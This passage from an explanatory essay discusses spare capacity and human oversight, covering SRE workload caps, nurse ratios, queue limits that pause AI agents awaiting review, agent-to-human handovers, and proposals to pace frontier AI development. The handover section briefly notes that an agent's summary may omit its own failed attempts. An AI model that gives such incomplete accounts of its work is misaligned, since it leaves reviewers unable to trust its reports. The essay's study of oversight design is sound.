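Woods describes three ways systems become brittle. Problems can multiply faster than people can respond, as they did for Southwest's crew schedulers. Groups can work at cross-purposes, like the ward staff who protected themselves by saying an empty bed was still being cleaned. People can also stick to an old plan even as evidence against it builds up, which Woods thinks happened before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

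*Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory on a failed high-speed train. The V250 began running between Amsterdam and Brussels in December 2012. The operators withdrew it less than six weeks later, after ice caused one train to lose a base plate. They had already cancelled the older service on the route and had no fallback. Because of rigid contracts, the companies involved were also reluctant to share spare capacity.

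The case matched 21 of the 24 patterns that Moerman and colleagues drew from the theory. That is weaker support than it sounds, because one researcher coded the evidence and the team chose a well-known failure. A theory this general might fit many failures in hindsight. One of the three mismatches was capacity for manoeuvre, which the people running the project had not recognised and which has no agreed measure. Managers can learn more from the theory about what to look for than about how large a reserve to keep.

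### Limits on workload

Google applies a rule like the one in the example to the engineers who keep its services running. Google's *Introduction* to their work describes a 50% cap on the time they spend on tickets, on-call duty and manual tasks. They spend the rest on projects, many of which reduce such work later. According to Google's *Eliminating Toil*, the company set the cap because routine work "can quickly fill 100% of everyone's time" if nobody limits it.

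O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that when a team exceeds the 50% cap, managers send the excess work to the developers of the product that caused it. This relocates the work to people who can fix the cause and now have a reason to, but they build fewer features as a result. Google calls the cap an "advertised goal", so it may be exceeded under pressure more easily than a legal limit would.

Nurse staffing laws are stricter, and researchers have measured their effects. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals to average no more than four patients per nurse by day and seven at night. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021, *The Lancet*) compared these hospitals with 28 that the rule didn't cover. Over two years, the odds of a patient dying within 30 days of admission fell by 11% in the hospitals under the rule and did not change significantly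 in the others. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

The state didn't choose the hospitals at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. The study also counted patients, not hard decisions. But a ratio helps counter the law of stretched systems because it stays the same when software makes each patient quicker to look after. If an AI scribe saved every nurse an hour a shift, a Queensland hospital already at the limit could not use that hour to give each nurse a fifth patient. It could still give the nurses more paperwork, because a cap on one kind of work doesn't limit other kinds.

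### Letting the queue slow the agents

When air traffic managers expect more aircraft in a sector than its controllers can handle, they hold flights on the ground. An organisation can likewise make its agents stop when too much of their work is waiting for review.

Suppose the reviewer from the queue example can check 40 items a day, and an agent can produce 44. If the agent stops whenever K items are unreviewed, counting the one under review, the reviewer is free for this share of the time:

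Free share = (ρ − 1) / (ρᴷ⁺¹ − 1)

Here ρ is the agent's rate divided by the reviewer's, or 1.1.

| Limit on unreviewed items | Reviewed each day | Average wait | Reviewer's free time each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.8 | 26 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 10 | 37.8 | 1 hour 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20 | 39.4 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| None | 40 | Keeps growing | None |

With a limit of five, the organisation gets about five fewer items reviewed a day, and the reviewer has an hour for whatever turns out to be difficult. The agent is idle for part of the day, but that usually costs much less than an expert's time. Zoox similarly takes robotaxis out of service when its remote staff are stretched.

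A reviewer can get around a limit like this by approving items faster, which restarts the agent. A manager who wants more output may encourage this. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

Planting one error in every 50 items would take 2% of the reviewer's time. At 40 items a day, the reviewer would meet four planted errors in a five-day week. A reviewer who missed half of them would catch all four in only one week out of 16, so the manager would soon notice serious inattention. A reviewer who missed one in ten would catch all four in about two weeks out of three, so the manager would need months of results to notice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance.

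A less intrusive option is for the agent to finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, after software has checked whatever doesn't require judgment. In the Claude Code figures, users rejected whole plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that batch review could help. But reviewing a plan is different from reviewing finished work, and Mitchell and colleagues, who propose batch review, did not measure its effect on the people overseeing agents.

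### Keeping people in practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions. The insurance clerk whose agent took over 90 easy claims could keep nine of them. At four minutes each, they would take 36 minutes of the six hours the agent freed. The clerk would still see ordinary claims, which helps in noticing odd ones. If the agent also processed those nine claims separately, the company could compare 45 pairs of answers a week and learn how often the clerk and the agent disagree.

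The colonoscopy studies disagreed on whether doctors lose any skill, so it is uncertain how much this practice would save. But it takes only a tenth of the freed time, which makes it worth doing as a precaution. It would be harder to justify if the clerk had to practise on half the claims.

People can also record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This is meant to stop them from anchoring on its answer, and it leaves a record that someone can check later. The antibody experiments support the idea, since teams did better when the technician went first. But a reviewer who works out every answer first saves hardly any time, so it makes more sense to reserve the method for high-stakes decisions and a random sample of the rest.

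People may also resist systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike them. Employers would make this worse by rewarding overseers for the number of items they close, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

### Handing cases over earlier

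When automation hands over control late, as in the aviation incidents that Rayo and colleagues re-analysed, the person taking over has little time, and a large transfer gives them a lot to understand at once. Woods recommends acting before saturation and displaying what the automated systems will do next, so that people can prepare.

The Taobao trial suggests that timing matters for agents too. The chats that workers took over ran longest when software called them in only after detecting frustration, though some of the extra length may have come from the customers' problems rather than the timing.

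Earlier handovers give people more time for each case but also more cases to handle. Suppose each of 100 cases must be settled within an hour. An agent settles 80 within 5 minutes and another 12 within 20 minutes, but can't settle the last 8. If it hands over every unsettled case after 5 minutes, people get 20 cases with 55 minutes left for each. If it waits 20 minutes, they get 8 cases with 40 minutes left for each. At half an hour of work per case, the earlier handover takes ten hours of people's time instead of four. The extra six hours are worthwhile only if having 15 more minutes for each case often prevents serious harm. Otherwise, the agent could send a warning after 5 minutes and keep working, and a person could step in only where delay looked dangerous.

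Hospitals have good evidence on what a handover should contain. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard way. The doctor going off duty stated how ill the patient was, summarised the case, listed what remained to be done and explained what to do if things went wrong. The doctor coming on duty then repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while the spoken handover took about as long per patient as before.

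The study compared the same hospitals before and after, so something else may have improved in the meantime. It also concerned handovers between people. An agent can write the summary and the list, but it may leave out its own failed attempts. A person who only skims the summary also won't repeat it back. Repeating it back takes time, which is another reason to slow the agent when many cases arrive together.

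### Pacing AI development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a broader check on the pace of progress. He opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

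Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. People could examine the new model during that time.

The company could continue its research with the older model, so a 75-day wait would delay progress by less than 75 days. If the new model made research 50% faster, it would do 75 days of the old model's work in 50 days, and the delay would be 25 days. If it made research ten times as fast, the delay would be 67.5 days. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI was speeding up research most, which is when reviewers would be most likely to fall behind.

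Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Safety and security staff may still use the model during those days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

Even 90 days might not be enough. METR took nearly four months to publish its warning about Anthropic's July models. Evaluators who work inside the company should be faster, but a waiting period helps only if enough of them are free to use it.

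Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. These are the company's own figures, but if they are accurate, it used time for review that it could have used to get ahead.

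David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that its rules would benefit established companies by keeping out competitors. Sacks argued that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't.

This criticism applies more to the audits than to the wait. An audit costs a small company a larger share of its income, while a wait most hurts a company whose new model is far better than its last. According to Parekh, the rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most of the businesses Sacks has in mind. But that exemption has a drawback, because VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. A challenger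 that had just reached the frontier might also have to wait while trying to catch up.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different concern about Amodei's first essay, published in September. Karpf agreed that the commercial race was dangerous, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A law would partly address this concern, but someone would still have to decide when a model is "significantly" stronger, and most of the people best able to judge work for the companies or for a few organisations such as METR. Unless governments train or hire more such experts, the speed limit would give the same few people another hard decision.

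### Patients who wait for an empty slot

The main objection to keeping capacity free is that it also harms people. A hospital that keeps an operating theatre empty for emergencies could have used it to treat somebody on the waiting list. Delaying an AI model may likewise delay a treatment it would have helped researchers find.

Suppose a hospital has a long waiting list, and an average of one emergency operation a day arrives at random (following a Poisson distribution). The table shows what happens over 250 working days if the hospital holds some slots open each day:

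| Slots held each day | Emergencies without a held slot | Held slots left unused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0 |
| 1 | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | 26 | 276 |
| 3 | 6 | 506 |

The first slot is easy to defend, since it provides for 158 emergencies and goes unused on 92 days. The second provides for 66 more emergencies but means 184 fewer operations for people on the waiting list, or about three for each emergency. For the third slot, the ratio is more than 11 to one. A second slot is worthwhile only if going without it harms an emergency patient more than a longer wait harms three people on the list. This may well be true for a ruptured artery but not for a broken wrist that can wait until morning.

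One reply to the objection is that full schedules also make people wait. In the queue example, waits grew steeply as the reviewer ran out of spare time. When capacity is enough to meet demand, some slack shortens everyone's wait. This reply fails when a waiting list never clears, because an unused hour then means one fewer patient treated.

Spare capacity doesn't have to be idle. Google's engineers spend half their time on projects that they can put down during an outage. A hospital could offer an unused slot at noon to a nearby patient who has agreed to come at short notice. If it filled half of the unused slots this way, the second slot would mean about 1.4 lost operations for each emergency instead of nearly three. But some work can't stop halfway, and a manager may gradually come to treat the interruptible projects as commitments.

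The objection to keeping capacity in reserve is right when cases arrive steadily and can wait without getting much worse. A clinic with a two-year waiting list for routine cataract operations should fill nearly every slot. Reserves are more valuable when urgent cases arrive unpredictably and become harder to resolve with delay, as in intensive care or during a spreading computer failure.

A staffing cap can also move the harm to where it is less visible. Queensland's hospitals could hire more nurses, but suppose a ward with 28 beds can find only six. At four patients per nurse, it has to close four beds, and the four patients who would have used them may wait in an emergency department that the ratio doesn't cover. The ward's nurses could give each patient proper attention, but emergency staff would have to decide which of the four could safely wait longest. To prevent that, the state would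 have to limit the emergency department's load as well, or pay enough to attract a seventh nurse.
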